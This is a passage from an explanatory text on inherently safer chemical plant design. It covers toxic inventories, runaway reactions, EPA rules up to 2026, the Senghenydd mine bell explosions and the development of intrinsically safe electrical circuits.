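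These two distances give a rough idea of how much a smaller stock would help. If the concentration at every point is proportional to the amount released, a tenth of the MIC would produce 0.5 parts per million where the full amount produced 5, so the outer limit would shrink from 28 miles to 9. A tenfold cut would therefore reduce the reach of this toxic cloud to about a third, compared with about a half for a blast. The estimate for the cloud ignores the way a dense vapour spreads along the ground.

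A plant without storage still makes MIC as fast as it uses it. At Institute's peak consumption of 100,000 pounds a day, that would be about 30 kilograms a minute. If a pipe broke or the pesticide unit stopped, a person or a device would have to shut down the MIC unit. The small inventory limits how much can escape suddenly, but the total released in a continuing leak grows until the flow is stopped.

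### Moderate: the same material in a milder state

The disaster at Flixborough came from the cyclohexane in the reactors, which the plant had heated to 155°C, about 75 degrees above its normal boiling point, and kept liquid under pressure. The site's storage tanks held another 330,000 gallons of cyclohexane, more than 1,000 tonnes, but according to the Department of Employment's report this stock had no effect on the disaster.

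When such a liquid escapes, part of it boils at once, using its own stored heat. The fraction that does so is approximately

$$f = \frac{c\,(T - T_b)}{h}$$

where $c$ is the specific heat, $T$ the temperature of the liquid, $T_b$ its boiling point and $h$ the heat needed to vaporise a kilogram. For cyclohexane, with a specific heat of about 2.2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree and a heat of vaporisation of about 360 kilojoules per kilogram, the result is about 46 per cent. The violent boiling also breaks much of the remaining liquid into a fine spray, which drifts with the vapour. Below its boiling point, the same liquid would form a pool and evaporate slowly.

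Refrigerating a stored liquid can reduce the danger from a release without reducing the amount stored. Hendershot gives figures for monomethylamine, a toxic gas that boils at about −6°C and that plants store as a liquid. In a release from a tank at 10°C, a life-threatening concentration would reach 1.9 kilometres. The distance falls to 1.1 kilometres at 3°C and 0.6 kilometres at −6°C.

Dilution can have a similar effect. Edwards notes that pure ammonia at 21°C has a vapour pressure of 8.8 atmospheres, so it needs a pressure vessel and vaporises quickly if the vessel fails. In a 19 per cent solution in water, the ammonia's pressure is well below one atmosphere, and a spill does not boil. Dilution lowers the rate at which ammonia escapes but not the total amount stored, so a plant has to store more than five tonnes of solution for every tonne of ammonia.

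The water remains in the solution during a power cut, but a refrigerated tank gradually warms up once its chiller stops, which makes the consequences of a leak worse. A large, well-insulated tank warms slowly enough to give operators time to repair the chiller.

Designers can also moderate whatever supplies heat to a process. In 1976, a runaway reaction at Seveso, Italy, released a toxic cloud from a reactor. Rogers and Hallam report that the plant used steam at 300°C to heat a process that never needed to exceed 160°C. The accepted explanation, they write, is that the hot upper walls warmed the top layer of an unattended batch to about 185°C, where the runaway began. Steam at 160 to 180°C could not have done this, however long it stayed on, because it could not heat the batch above its own temperature.

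### When a runaway cannot reach decomposition

In the most dangerous runaways, the intended reaction often overheats the mixture and starts a far more violent decomposition. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, give the example of T2 Laboratories in Florida, where an explosion killed four people in 2007 after the intended reaction ran out of control and set off a second one. In later tests, the second reaction raised the temperature by about 1,300 degrees a minute. By the time the vessel's pressure-relief device opened, nothing could have stopped the reaction.

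A designer can check for this danger with the earlier formula for the hottest possible batch, rewritten for each unit of volume. It gives the adiabatic temperature rise, the warming that would occur if no heat escaped:

$$\Delta T = \frac{\Delta H \times C}{\rho\, c}$$

Here $\Delta H$ is the heat given off per mole of reactant, $C$ is its concentration, $\rho$ is the density of the mixture and $c$ is its specific heat. If the starting temperature plus $\Delta T$ is below the temperature at which the contents decompose, the intended reaction cannot trigger the decomposition, even without cooling.

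Suppose a reaction gives off 120 kilojoules per mole at a concentration of 2 moles per litre, in a mixture with a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre and a specific heat of 2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree. Two moles per litre is 2,000 per cubic metre, so

$$\Delta T = \frac{120 \times 2{,}000}{1{,}000 \times 2} = 120 \text{ degrees}$$

The batch runs at 70°C, and the product decomposes at 140°C. The table shows what happens if the cooling fails in four versions of the process.

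| How the reactor runs | Share of reactant not yet reacted | Possible rise | Highest temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything charged at once | 100% | 120 degrees | 190°C |
| Everything at once, diluted to half the concentration | 100% | 60 degrees | 130°C |
| One reactant fed slowly and reacting as it arrives | 10% | 12 degrees | 82°C |
| One reactant fed slowly, but the stirrer has stopped | 70% | 84 degrees | 154°C |

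The all-at-once batch exceeds the decomposition temperature by 50 degrees. Dilution keeps the batch ten degrees below that temperature but doubles the volume needed for the same output, so moderating conflicts with minimising. The ten-degree margin is also small, because decomposition has no sharp starting point and a mixture held hot for hours may decompose at a lower temperature than one heated briefly.

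With slow feeding, the limit in this example is 70 divided by 120, or 58 per cent unreacted when the cooling and the feed stop. The real limit is somewhat lower, because part-way through the feed the vessel holds less liquid to absorb the heat.

Unreacted material can build up for several reasons besides a cold vessel. Rogers and Hallam warn that in processes that feed in hydrogen peroxide, the peroxide accumulates if the stirrer stops. When somebody restarts the stirrer, the accumulated peroxide reacts all at once and may throw the batch out of the vessel. The same can happen if the reaction never starts and the operators keep feeding.

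In one such process, the manufacturer replaced the peroxide with air. Unreacted air bubbles out, so it cannot accumulate, and shutting off the supply stops the reaction. The catalyst also stops working above 100°C, only 15 to 20 degrees above the normal operating temperature, so the chemistry itself limits the reaction without relying on a thermometer.

How much of an ingredient builds up can matter more than how dangerous it looks. Rogers and Hallam compare two ways of making 1,4-diaminobenzene, one using hydrogen gas and the other liquid hydrazine. The catalyst in the hydrazine process could fail temporarily, letting enough hydrazine build up for a runaway reaction. In the hydrogen process, very little hydrogen accumulates, and only in the space above the liquid. A designer going by the list of ingredients might still reject hydrogen because it is notoriously explosive.

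Some processes use no cooling in the reactor. In a nitrobenzene plant described by the University of Michigan, nearly all the heat of reaction goes into warming the liquid from 90°C to 135°C as it flows through. Secondary reactions could cause an explosion above 190°C, but even twice the normal temperature rise would take the liquid only to 180°C. A cooling failure therefore cannot cause a runaway there. Feed that is too hot or too concentrated still could, so the plant has relief valves.

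### Simplify: fewer chances to make a mistake

Simplifying a plant usually leaves the hazardous material where it is and removes opportunities for error. AIChE describes a plant where staff found important relief valves installed backwards after maintenance. The inlet and outlet flanges were identical, so a valve looked right either way round. The plant changed the flanges so that each valve would fit only in the correct direction. Plants also commonly give nitrogen lines their own type of fitting so that nobody can connect an air or water hose to them.

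Layout also affects how likely operators are to make mistakes. One start-up procedure required an operator to climb the stairs three times to work a set of valves in the right order, and a mistake could be dangerous. Moving the valves so that one climb was enough made mistakes less likely. According to Hendershot's slides, an operator facing a group of similar displays that differ only in their labels picks the wrong one about 3 times in 1,000, but only about 1 time in 2,000 if lines on the panel show how the displays relate to the process.

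A sixfold improvement is worth having, but it doesn't make the accident any less severe if the operator does misread the display. The special flange is a stronger safeguard because it makes one mistake physically impossible, but somebody had to notice that mistake first, and a valve fitted the right way round can still stick. Simplification helps most where it removes equipment. Murphy and Ackroyd suggest stacking vessels so that liquid flows down by gravity, which eliminates the pump and any leak from it.

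Hendershot describes a device that prevents any single mistake from overcharging a batch reactor, though it doesn't cap the total quantity added. Too much of a certain ingredient would cause a runaway reaction, so the plant measures it in a small tank that holds exactly one charge and overflows back to storage if overfilled. A three-way valve lets the tank fill from storage or drain into the reactor, but never both at once. An operator could still overcharge the reactor by filling and emptying the tank many times, and the runaway would be just as violent.

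## What inherently safer design costs and how it has fared

A designer who limits the amount of hazardous material in a plant doesn't have to list everything that might go wrong there. But someone still has to know which materials are hazardous, and replacing one can introduce an unnoticed hazard. Changing an existing plant can also be expensive, which has made it hard to require inherently safer design by law. The US government has proposed repealing most of the main federal requirement before plants have to comply with it.

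### The list a designer still needs

Inherently safer design still needs a list of hazards, because a process is safer only with respect to a named hazard. Hendershot writes in CEP that any change that reduces one hazard also affects others and may introduce new ones. An engineer who calls a new process safer overall must therefore have compared it with the old one hazard by hazard, and that comparison misses any hazard not on the list.

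A list of hazards is much shorter than a list of failures, because the engineer has to know what the materials can do but not how they might escape. Reactions between materials make the list of hazards longer, but still manageable. Twenty substances on a site, counting air, water and rust, form 190 pairs, which a laboratory could test.

This seems right for hazards that somebody has thought to look for, but refrigerants created one that nobody had foreseen. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which is toxic and flammable, or sulphur dioxide, which is toxic and corrosive. According to Hendershot, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use in the 1930s to eliminate these hazards. They did so because they are very stable. In the 1970s, chemists realised that the same stability lets CFCs survive long enough to reach the upper atmosphere, where they destroy ozone. Even a perfect study of how refrigerators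 leak would not have revealed this, because nobody had listed ozone damage as a hazard.

Some manufacturers have since gone back to a flammable refrigerant and limit the danger by using very little of it. Hendershot mentions home refrigerators with as little as 120 grams of isobutane, which makes about 50 litres of gas. If it all leaked and spread evenly through a 30-cubic-metre kitchen, it would make up less than 0.2 per cent of the air, about a tenth of the lowest concentration at which isobutane can burn. But before it spreads, it could form nearly 3 cubic metres of flammable mixture, so a fire is still possible, though the small amount of gas limits its size.

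### When less storage means more deliveries

Reducing a plant's stock of hazardous material can shift risk from the plant to the transport route. The National Research Council warns that a plant with less storage may need more shipments, and that towns along the route would probably have fewer resources for dealing with a leak than the plant's neighbours.

Reducing a plant's stock increases the number of deliveries only if each load has to be smaller. A plant that uses 1,000 tonnes a year in 20-tonne loads needs 50 deliveries a year, whether it stores 100 tonnes or 40. If it cuts its storage to 10 tonnes, it can no longer take a 20-tonne load, and with 5-tonne loads it needs 200 deliveries. If one delivery in 10,000 lost its whole load, such accidents would happen about once in 50 years instead of once in 200, but each would release a quarter as much. The average amount lost on the road would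 stay the same, while the largest possible release from storage would fall from 100 tonnes to 10.

A company can sometimes avoid this trade-off. Hendershot describes a plant built next door to its supplier of ethylene oxide, so that a pipeline replaced both the shipments and the storage tank.

### Chlorine at Blue Plains

The Blue Plains plant treats sewage from Washington, D.C., and its suburbs. In 2001 it disinfected the water with chlorine, which arrived in 90-ton rail cars. After the attacks of 11 September, its managers feared an attack on the chlorine, and within about two months they removed it and switched to sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of household bleach.

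Safeguards are a weaker defence against attackers than against accidents. If two independent safeguards each fail once in 100 demands, both will fail together by chance only once in 10,000, but an attacker who knows about both can disable them at the same time. Removing the chlorine from a site prevents attackers from releasing it there.

AIChE points out that a water works that switches from chlorine to bleach may transfer the risk to the bleach factory by increasing the amount of chlorine needed there. The switch is a good one if the factory is remote, or makes its chlorine on site and uses it immediately, but it is much less attractive if the factory is in another suburb and receives chlorine by rail.

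Removing a hazard also avoids the dilemma of whether to publicize it. People who live near a hazardous plant need to know what it holds, but an attacker can use the same information. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs an online database of such plants. For security reasons, EPA's proposed rule *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) would remove the database's map and limit searches to the name of a county or plant.

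### Bayer's options at Institute

In August 2008 a pressure vessel exploded at a pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, then owned by Bayer CropScience, killing two employees. According to the National Research Council, debris hit a steel mat shielding a tank about 70 feet (21 metres) away that held 6,700 gallons (25,000 litres) of MIC, the chemical that leaked at Bhopal. The tank survived, but the US Chemical Safety Board found that debris could have struck a vent pipe and released the MIC. The Board asked the Council to examine the alternatives.

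Bayer had considered four broad options.

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the existing process | Very pure MIC and much less waste water | A large stock of MIC |
| Make the pesticides without MIC | No MIC to release | Possibly a less pure product |
| Make MIC and use it immediately | No MIC in storage | Extensive redesign and a less pure product |
| Rearrange the equipment to store less | Less MIC stored and moved around the site | Some MIC still in storage |

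The purity of the MIC was partly a safety matter. Aldicarb, one of the pesticides, is highly toxic if swallowed, inhaled or absorbed through the skin, so the company bound it to gypsum granules to reduce dust. The National Research Council explains that impurities in the MIC could spoil the coating and make the granules clump in farmers' equipment.

Other ways of making MIC also had drawbacks. The cyanate process, for example, avoids phosgene but produces about 1.5 kilograms of solid waste for every kilogram of MIC. At the plant's highest output of 40 million pounds (18,000 tonnes) of MIC a year, it would have produced about 27,000 tonnes of waste annually. The process also works in batches, so the plant would still have had to store some MIC.

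No option was best in every category. The existing process exposed neighbours to more danger from stored MIC but less from polluted streams, so choosing a process required judging how much each risk mattered. The Council suggested that companies use formal decision analysis, in which people state those judgements openly. The Council didn't have the time or resources for a full analysis of costs. Commercial and legal pressure removed the hazard before anyone had settled which process was safest. EPA cancelled aldicarb's registration, local residents sued to stop the restart, and in March 2011 Bayer gave up making MIC. Institute had been the only American site that stored large quantities of it.

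### Why safety indices disagree

An index is meant to reduce such comparisons to a single number. Anna-Mari Heikkilä's *Inherent Safety in Process Plant Design* (1999) presents one that designers can use before they work out the plant in detail. It assigns penalty points for the chemistry (heat of reaction, unwanted interactions, flammability, explosiveness, toxicity and corrosiveness) and for the process (inventory, temperature, pressure, type of equipment and overall arrangement). The process with the lowest total is rated the safest.

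Toxicity can score up to six points, and most other items up to four or five. The table shows five of the scores for two invented processes. Process A uses a small amount of a very poisonous substance under mild conditions, while process B uses a larger amount of a flammable liquid, hot and under pressure.

| Score | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (0–6) | 6 | 2 |
| Flammability (0–4) | 2 | 3 |
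| Inventory (0–5) | 1 | 3 |
| Temperature (0–4) | 0 | 2 |
| Pressure (0–4) | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 11 |
| Total if toxicity counts double | 15 | 13 |

Process A ranks better on the first total and process B on the second, although neither process has changed. The National Research Council found no consensus on which measures are most reliable and called the justification for such scales unclear. It also noted that a plant's owner, workers and neighbours may weigh a fire against a toxic leak differently, which a fixed scale cannot reflect.

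Indices also differ in what they count. An earlier one, published by David Edwards and Duncan Lawrence in 1993, includes the yield of each reaction, which Heikkilä's leaves out. It also adds up the scores for all the steps, so it penalises long routes, whereas Heikkilä scores the worst conditions in the process.

Scoring in bands also hides some improvements. In Heikkilä's index, process inventories of 12 and 45 tonnes both score two points, although an explosion of the smaller one would reach about a third less far. An index is useful for discarding plainly bad options early, but a difference of a point or two means little.

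### Local rules and what they can prove

Contra Costa County in California, which has several oil refineries, and the state of New Jersey both require companies to review inherently safer options for certain hazardous substances. The county's 1999 ordinance also requires companies to adopt these options as far as is feasible, but New Jersey does not.

The city of Richmond, in Contra Costa County, has its own version of the ordinance. It did not prevent a fire at Chevron's refinery there in 2012, when a corroded pipe leaked and about 15,000 people sought medical treatment. Chevron's specialists had recommended closer inspection or a more resistant steel.

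In 2019, EPA found that accident rates in places with inherently safer design rules were no lower than the national rate, and concluded that a national requirement would probably not work. But in 2022 it decided that the New Jersey figures could not support any conclusion, because the relevant industries there had at most two accidents a year.

The second reading is sounder. If accidents happen about once a year, we would expect about ten in a decade, but chance alone could easily make that seven or thirteen, so the effect of a rule that prevented a third of them might go unnoticed. Counting accidents also misses the main benefit of a smaller inventory, which is that it makes accidents less severe.

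### The federal rule of 2024

EPA declined to require these reviews nationally in 1996, arguing that companies already adopted safer alternatives as opportunities arose. It required them in 2017, dropped the requirement in 2019 and restored it in a stronger form in 2024.

The 2024 rule makes refineries and chemical plants in the strictest tier of EPA's accident-prevention programme evaluate safer technologies. It sets further requirements for 662 plants: those within a mile of another such plant, refineries that use hydrogen fluoride to make petrol components, and plants that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis. These plants must also study whether inherently safer options are practicable and adopt at least one safety measure. That measure can be passive, or an equally protective combination of active and procedural measures, so a plant could comply without reducing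 its inventory of hazardous chemicals.

In March 2025 EPA announced that it would reconsider the rule. In February 2026 it proposed to drop these duties for existing plants and to require only an evaluation for new processes in the strictest tier. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) predicted a final decision later in the year, but on 24 September *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, from the environmental law group Earthjustice, still described the change as a proposal. Under the 2024 rule, plants have until 10 May 2027 to comply. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) reports that industry, states and environmental groups have all sued over successive versions of the rule, and that most of the cases are pending but dormant.

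### Is the requirement worth its cost?

Companies told EPA in the 1990s that they often analysed safer options anyway when they designed new processes. In 2026 EPA argued that owners know their plants best, that layers of ordinary safeguards may work just as well, and that changing a process can introduce new hazards. Replacing or modifying a refinery's hydrogen fluoride unit can cost $50 million to $900 million. The National Research Council says safer chemistry is easiest to adopt before a plant is built. However, a rule for new processes does not reduce the inventories at existing plants.

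EPA's main economic argument is a break-even test. EPA estimates that the studies and safety measures would cost the 662 plants $209 million a year. Accidents at those plants cost an average of $278 million a year from 2014 to 2023, so the requirement would have to prevent three-quarters of that cost to pay for itself. EPA knows of no data suggesting that it would prevent that much.

That test is reliable only if ten years of accidents are a fair sample, which they may not be for rare disasters. Suppose each of the 662 plants had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident costing $10 billion. Such accidents would cost an average of $662 million a year in total, more than twice the recorded figure, yet the chance of having none in ten years would be slightly better than even. Nobody knows the true probability, so neither this example nor the accident record can show whether the rule is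 worth its cost.

EPA also notes that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, and that most accidents with off-site effects happened at plants not subject to the stricter duties. By EPA's figures, though, the 662 plants that were subject to them made up about 6 per cent of the total and had 27 per cent of the accidents with off-site effects. Their share is high partly because a recent accident is one of the things that brings a plant under the duties.

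Advocates of the rule point to continuing harm. Earthjustice counts more than 2,800 incidents at plants in the federal programme since 2004, with 113 deaths and $6.74 billion in property damage, and argues that such disasters are preventable. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) reports that releases that injured or killed people had risen by nearly 50 per cent in recent years. This need not contradict EPA's falling total, since many reportable accidents hurt nobody.

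EPA proposes to replace the general duty with inspections of plants that have had accidents and, where necessary, enforcement to make them adopt safer technology. This approach targets plants with a known problem, and EPA regards a past accident as one of the best predictors of another. But it would tend to overlook plants that hold large toxic inventories but have never had a serious leak.

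## How mine signalling explosions led to limits on spark energy

The Universal Colliery at Senghenydd, in South Wales, produced about 1,200 cubic feet (34 cubic metres) a minute of firedamp, the miners' name for a gas that is mostly methane. Ventilation normally diluted it, but a roof fall could release far more at once. Since nobody could limit the gas, engineers had to control whatever might ignite it. Between 1914 and 1916, after a disaster at Senghenydd, British investigators worked out how to build an electric bell circuit whose sparks were too weak to ignite firedamp.

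### A bell rung with a knife

Engines at Senghenydd hauled the coal out in trains of about 24 trams, and men along the haulage roads signalled to the engine houses by electric bell. The Colliery Guardian (1914), a trade paper that summarised the official report on the disaster, describes the equipment. Two bare steel wires ran along one side of the road, 12 or 18 inches (30 or 46 centimetres) apart. They led to a bell and a battery of six to nine dry cells, each giving about 1.5 volts when new. To ring the bell, a man pressed the wires together or laid a knife or a file across them. He could do this anywhere along the road, so a spark could occur at any point along it.

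The bell was a trembler. Current in its coil pulled the hammer towards the gong, which opened a contact and cut off the current. A spring then pulled the hammer back and closed the contact again. This repeated switching produced a rapid series of sparks inside the bell, under an iron cover that was not gas-tight. Another spark occurred at the bare wires when the man lifted his knife.

### Why the coil makes the spark stronger

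While current flows, the magnetic field of the bell's coil stores energy:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}Li^2$$

Here $i$ is the current in amperes and $L$ is the coil's inductance in henries, which grows with the square of the number of turns of wire. When the circuit opens, the current begins to fall, and the coil generates a voltage that tends to keep it flowing:

$$V = L\,\frac{di}{dt}$$

This voltage is higher when the current falls faster. The coil of a Senghenydd bell had an inductance of 0.344 henry. If its current fell from 0.45 ampere to zero in 0.003 seconds, the average voltage would be about 52 volts, although a 4.5-volt battery is enough to drive that current. The extra voltage pushes current across the opening gap as a spark. W. M. Thornton, a professor of electrical engineering in Newcastle, found that the peak voltage was about ten times the battery voltage (Thornton, 1915, *A New Battery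 Signalling Bell*).

A coil in the circuit makes ignition much easier. Thornton (1914), in *The Limiting Conditions for the Safe Use of Electricity in Coal Mining*, reports that without a coil, it took a direct current of at least 1 ampere at 100 volts to ignite air containing 8 per cent methane. With a Senghenydd bell in the circuit, 0.45 ampere at 4.5 volts was enough.

### Bedwas and Senghenydd

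On 27 March 1912 an explosion occurred at Bedwas Colliery, also in South Wales. R. A. S. Redmayne, the Chief Inspector of Mines, later considered it proved beyond reasonable doubt that sparks from an electric bell had caused it. According to the Northern Mine Research Society's *UNIVERSAL. Senghenydd, Glamorganshire. 14th. October, 1913*, a circular dated 28 August 1912 drew the attention of mine owners throughout South Wales to the explosion.

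Senghenydd exploded fourteen months after that warning, on the morning of 14 October 1913. The explosion and the poisonous gases it left killed 439 men and boys, and a falling stone killed a rescuer. It remains Britain's worst mining disaster.

Nobody ever settled the cause. Redmayne thought the explosion had probably started on an incline in the Mafeking district, after heavy falls of roof released gas. He could find only two likely sources of ignition there: the signalling apparatus and sparks from the falling rock. Sparks from rock were a serious possibility, because early in 1914 an overman at another Welsh colliery had seen a blue flame about 3 feet (0.9 metres) long as a section of roof came down.

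The regulations called for precautions against "open sparking" where there was flammable gas. Counsel for the owners argued that the signalling sparks did not count because they were too weak to ignite gas. The Colliery Guardian reported in February 1914 that one witness at the inquiry said he would stake his reputation on the system's electrical safety. The first trials of a Senghenydd bell that the paper describes took place on 1 January 1914, eleven weeks after the explosion.

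### Two ignitions in twenty minutes

Robert Nelson, the electrical inspector of mines, ran those trials at the New Tredegar rescue station, with representatives of the owners and the miners' union watching. The testers connected a Senghenydd bell to two wires mounted as in the mine, surrounded the wires with gas and rubbed a knife edge along them. The Colliery Guardian reports that the gas ignited with nine cells, giving 13½ volts, but not at lower voltages.

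This result could have helped the owners. The cells in the mine were no longer new, and Nelson accepted evidence that the battery near the suspected spot had never exceeded 9 volts, although another witness had measured more than 10. But he told the inquiry that the margin between 9 and 13½ volts was far too small, and that a fault in the bell or the wiring could send a heavier current through the circuit. At 13½ volts, the gas had ignited only twice in 20 minutes, and Nelson was sure longer tests would produce ignitions at lower voltages.

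R. V. Wheeler, chief chemist to the government's Explosions in Mines Committee, soon proved him right. Wheeler used a wooden box of about half a cubic foot (14 litres), with a glass window and one end covered by oiled paper. A small fan mixed air with 8.2 per cent methane, one of the most easily ignited mixtures. A motor inside slowly turned four metal rods past a metal strip, making and breaking the circuit with each pass. With only the bell in the circuit, three cells were enough to ignite the gas.

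The machine also showed why the earlier trials had been misleading. The Colliery Guardian reports that at the lowest igniting voltage, Wheeler had needed 30 or 40 contacts by hand to get an explosion, whereas the turntable produced one at the first or second break. If each contact by hand has a 1 in 35 chance of igniting the gas, a trial of 20 contacts will produce no explosion 56 per cent of the time.

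### Voltage was the wrong thing to limit

Wheeler then added resistance to the circuit to imitate long signal wires, and counted the cells needed for ignition each time.

| Resistance in circuit | Cells needed | Voltage | Current (amperes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell only (10 ohms) | 3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| Bell + 10 ohms | 5 | 7.5 | 0.40 |
| Bell + 20 ohms | 7 | 10.5 | 0.35 |
| Bell + 30 ohms | 11 | 16.5 | 0.40 |
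| Bell + 50 ohms | 15 | 22.5 | 0.35 |

The voltage needed for ignition rose fivefold, while the current hardly changed. Wheeler concluded that there would be little risk below 25 volts if extra resistance kept the current under 0.30 ampere.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how far from the battery a spark could ignite gas at Senghenydd. At 9 volts, a spark could ignite gas if the wires added no more than about 15 ohms. A mile of the wire had a resistance of about 13 ohms, and the current travelled out along one wire and back along the other, so the limit would have been a little over half a mile (0.9 kilometres). The real distance was probably shorter, because old cells have more internal resistance than new ones.

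A second bell had the same resistance but an inductance of only 0.135 henry, and it needed five cells and 0.7 ampere to cause ignition. By the formula for stored energy, the Senghenydd bell's coil held 35 millijoules at its igniting current and the second bell's held 33, about the energy a one-gram paper clip gains in falling 3.5 metres. These similar values fit Thornton's rule that coils of different inductance become dangerous at the same stored energy.

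But the rule did not hold for every kind of break. In later tests with a rapid mechanical break, a 0.27-henry coil needed 0.82 ampere to ignite gas and a 2-henry coil needed only 0.09 ampere, so the stored energy at ignition fell from 91 millijoules to 8. Wheeler and Thornton concluded that ignition depends on the stored energy when the circuit opens slowly and on the voltage from the coil when the circuit opens quickly.

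Ignition also depended on what made contact with the signal wires. *Investigations into a System of Electric Bell Signalling for Use in Collieries* (Watts, 1914) describes tests in coke-oven gas, which ignites more easily than methane. The testers connected a condenser, a device that stores electric charge, across the wires to absorb energy from the spark. The gas did not ignite when they rubbed the two wires together, even with ten cells, but it exploded with three cells when they used a piece of steel file instead, as a miner might.

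A file's rough surface can also make and break the circuit many times in one stroke. Experiments described in The Colliery Guardian (1916) showed that repeated sparks are more dangerous than a single one. A single spark at 7 volts did not ignite a mixture of coal gas and air, but the continuous sparking of a trembler ignited it after one second. At 5 volts, the trembler took ten seconds.

### Designing for the worst spark

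British law already limited signalling batteries to 25 volts. After Senghenydd, Wheeler and Thornton advised against lowering the limit in a joint report for the Home Office, which The Colliery Guardian's *Electric Signalling in Mines* (1916) sets out. Some ordinary bells were dangerous at 3 or 4 volts, while some with devices to suppress sparks were safe at 25. A limit of 15 volts would have made most bells harder to ring without making them safe.

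Wheeler's limit of 0.30 ampere did not protect against every bell either. The joint report covers 14 bells without special protection, and at 25 volts each could ignite gas at 0.23 ampere or less. Three needed more current to ring than to cause an explosion. Relays, small electromagnets that switch on a bell in a separate circuit, work on much less current, but they were not necessarily safe, because their coils have more turns and therefore more inductance. The most common types were dangerous with more than four wet cells, and mines rarely used fewer than six.

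Wheeler and Thornton proposed setting a maximum battery strength and then giving the bell enough resistance that even a short circuit could not produce a current strong enough to cause ignition. The worst case is a man bridging the wires right beside the bell, where the wires add almost no resistance. If that spark is harmless, a spark farther along the mine road is too, so nobody has to predict where or why the wires might touch.

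One bell limited the current with a coil of brass wire, which has about six times the resistance of copper. A 25-volt battery of wet Leclanché cells, a type with high internal resistance, could drive at most 0.16 ampere through the coil, too little to ignite the gas. The bell would still ring with more than 200 ohms of extra resistance in the circuit.

The margin was very thin, because the same bell ignited gas at 0.17 ampere and 22 volts. A 25-volt battery of dry cells, which had lower internal resistance, could drive 0.19 ampere through it. The circuit's safety therefore depended on the type of battery as well as its rated voltage.

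Other designs weakened the spark by diverting the coil's energy away from the gap. The Colliery Guardian describes one in which the maker added a second winding, its ends joined together, around the same iron core. When the main current stopped, the collapsing magnetic field drove a current around the second winding, which slowed the collapse and reduced the voltage at the gap. A bell built this way ignited gas only at 41 volts and 1.14 amperes.

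Thornton preferred a shunt, a resistance that gave the coil's current another path when the circuit opened. It had to go across the coil, because a resistance across the trembler contact weakened the spark there but strengthened the one at the signal wires. When Wheeler tested Thornton's special circuits on the second bell, the number of dry cells needed for ignition rose from 5 to 15.

The owners had been right that a spark can be too weak to ignite gas. Thornton had told the inquiry that even quite large sparks could be harmless and that "the eye was no guide". But the owners wrongly assumed that the sparks were too weak from a bell that could ignite gas with three cells.

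### Who controls the battery?

A letter to The Colliery Guardian in August 1916 pointed out a weakness in the new approach. An electrician might install the right number of cells, but when they ran down and the bell grew faint, the man in charge might add more. The writer was promoting a rival system that used a pull wire and an enclosed switch, but the objection was sound, because a limit calculated for one battery does not hold for a stronger one.

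Official testing later dealt with part of this problem. Ericsson Telephones' *Mining Telephones, Switchboards and Apparatus* (1933), a manufacturer's bulletin, says that the Mines Department began to test and certify bells and relays for bare-wire signalling in 1919. Until then, mines had relied almost entirely on makers' own judgement. The department opened a testing station in Sheffield in 1926. It required bells and relays connected in parallel on bare wires to share a battery of a certified type, whose internal resistance limited the energy available. It ruled out accumulators (rechargeable batteries) because their resistance was too low. The inspectors' approval therefore covered the battery as well, although someone could still fit the wrong one.

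By then the aim had also broadened. The bulletin's definition of "intrinsically safe" covers sparks inside as well as outside the apparatus, and any fault in the wiring. Ericsson warned that a telephone in an office above ground had to meet the same standard if anyone could connect it to an underground line, because it could feed energy into the mine.

In August 1936, the first certificate for surface industry covered an instrument that repeated readings at a distance, for use where coke-oven gas might mix with air. BSI's formal standard followed in November 1945, but according to Hutcheon the technique did not become well established until the 1960s.

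## How much energy ignites a gas and how the limit is tested

Wheeler and Thornton had to test bells one by one because they had no general figure for how strong a spark could safely be. Engineers now have such figures for four classes of gas, and a standard machine for testing whether a circuit's sparks can ignite a gas in each class. Both come from IEC 60079-11, the international standard for intrinsic safety, whose 2023 text is reprinted unaltered in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Explosive Atmospheres* (2024). The limits are not exact, because a spark of the same strength near the limit may ignite the gas on one occasion and not on the next.

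### Why a weak spark dies out

A spark heats a thin channel of gas to a very high temperature. According to *Spark Ignition* (Bane, 2010), the channel then sends out a blast wave and expands into a small ball of hot gas, which draws in cooler gas along the electrodes. If chemical reactions inside the ball produce heat faster than it escapes through the surface, a self-sustaining flame forms after roughly 10 to 100 microseconds. Otherwise the ball cools and goes out.

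A bigger ball is more likely to survive because it has less surface relative to its volume, just as a large reactor runs away more easily than a small one. A rough estimate of the energy needed for ignition is therefore the heat that brings a ball of some critical width $d$ to flame temperature:

$$E \approx \frac{\pi}{6}\,d^3 q$$

Here $q$ is the heat content of gas at flame temperature, about 400 microjoules per cubic millimetre. A ball of gas 1 millimetre wide needs about 210 microjoules, and a ball half as wide needs 26. Hydrogen burns much faster than methane, so a smaller ball of it can release heat faster than it loses it.

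The minimum ignition energy of a gas is the smallest spark energy that has ignited its most easily ignited mixture with air in experiments. Commonly quoted values are about 280 microjoules for methane, 250 for propane, 70 for ethylene and 17 for hydrogen. A one-gram paper clip gains 17 microjoules by falling less than 2 millimetres.

Designers use limits set for equipment groups, or classes of atmosphere, each represented by one test gas, rather than a separate limit for every gas. Methane represents Group I (mines), propane Group IIA, ethylene Group IIB and hydrogen Group IIC. To place another gas in Group II, laboratories usually compare the current that ignites it with the current that ignites methane, or measure how narrow a gap must be to stop its flame. Dusts form Group III, and the standard applies the IIB spark limits to them. A circuit whose sparks are too weak to ignite hydrogen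 will not ignite the other three gases by sparking either, but it has to work on much less energy.

### Four wires and a cadmium disc

The spark test apparatus resembles Wheeler's wooden box with its four turning rods. A chamber of at least 250 cubic centimetres, strong enough to withstand 15 bar, holds the explosive mixture. Inside, a motor turns a brass holder at about 80 turns a minute. Four tungsten wires, each 0.2 millimetres thick, stick out 11 millimetres from the holder towards a cadmium disc 10 millimetres away, so they bend and drag across it. The disc has two slots and turns the other way at about 19 turns a minute.

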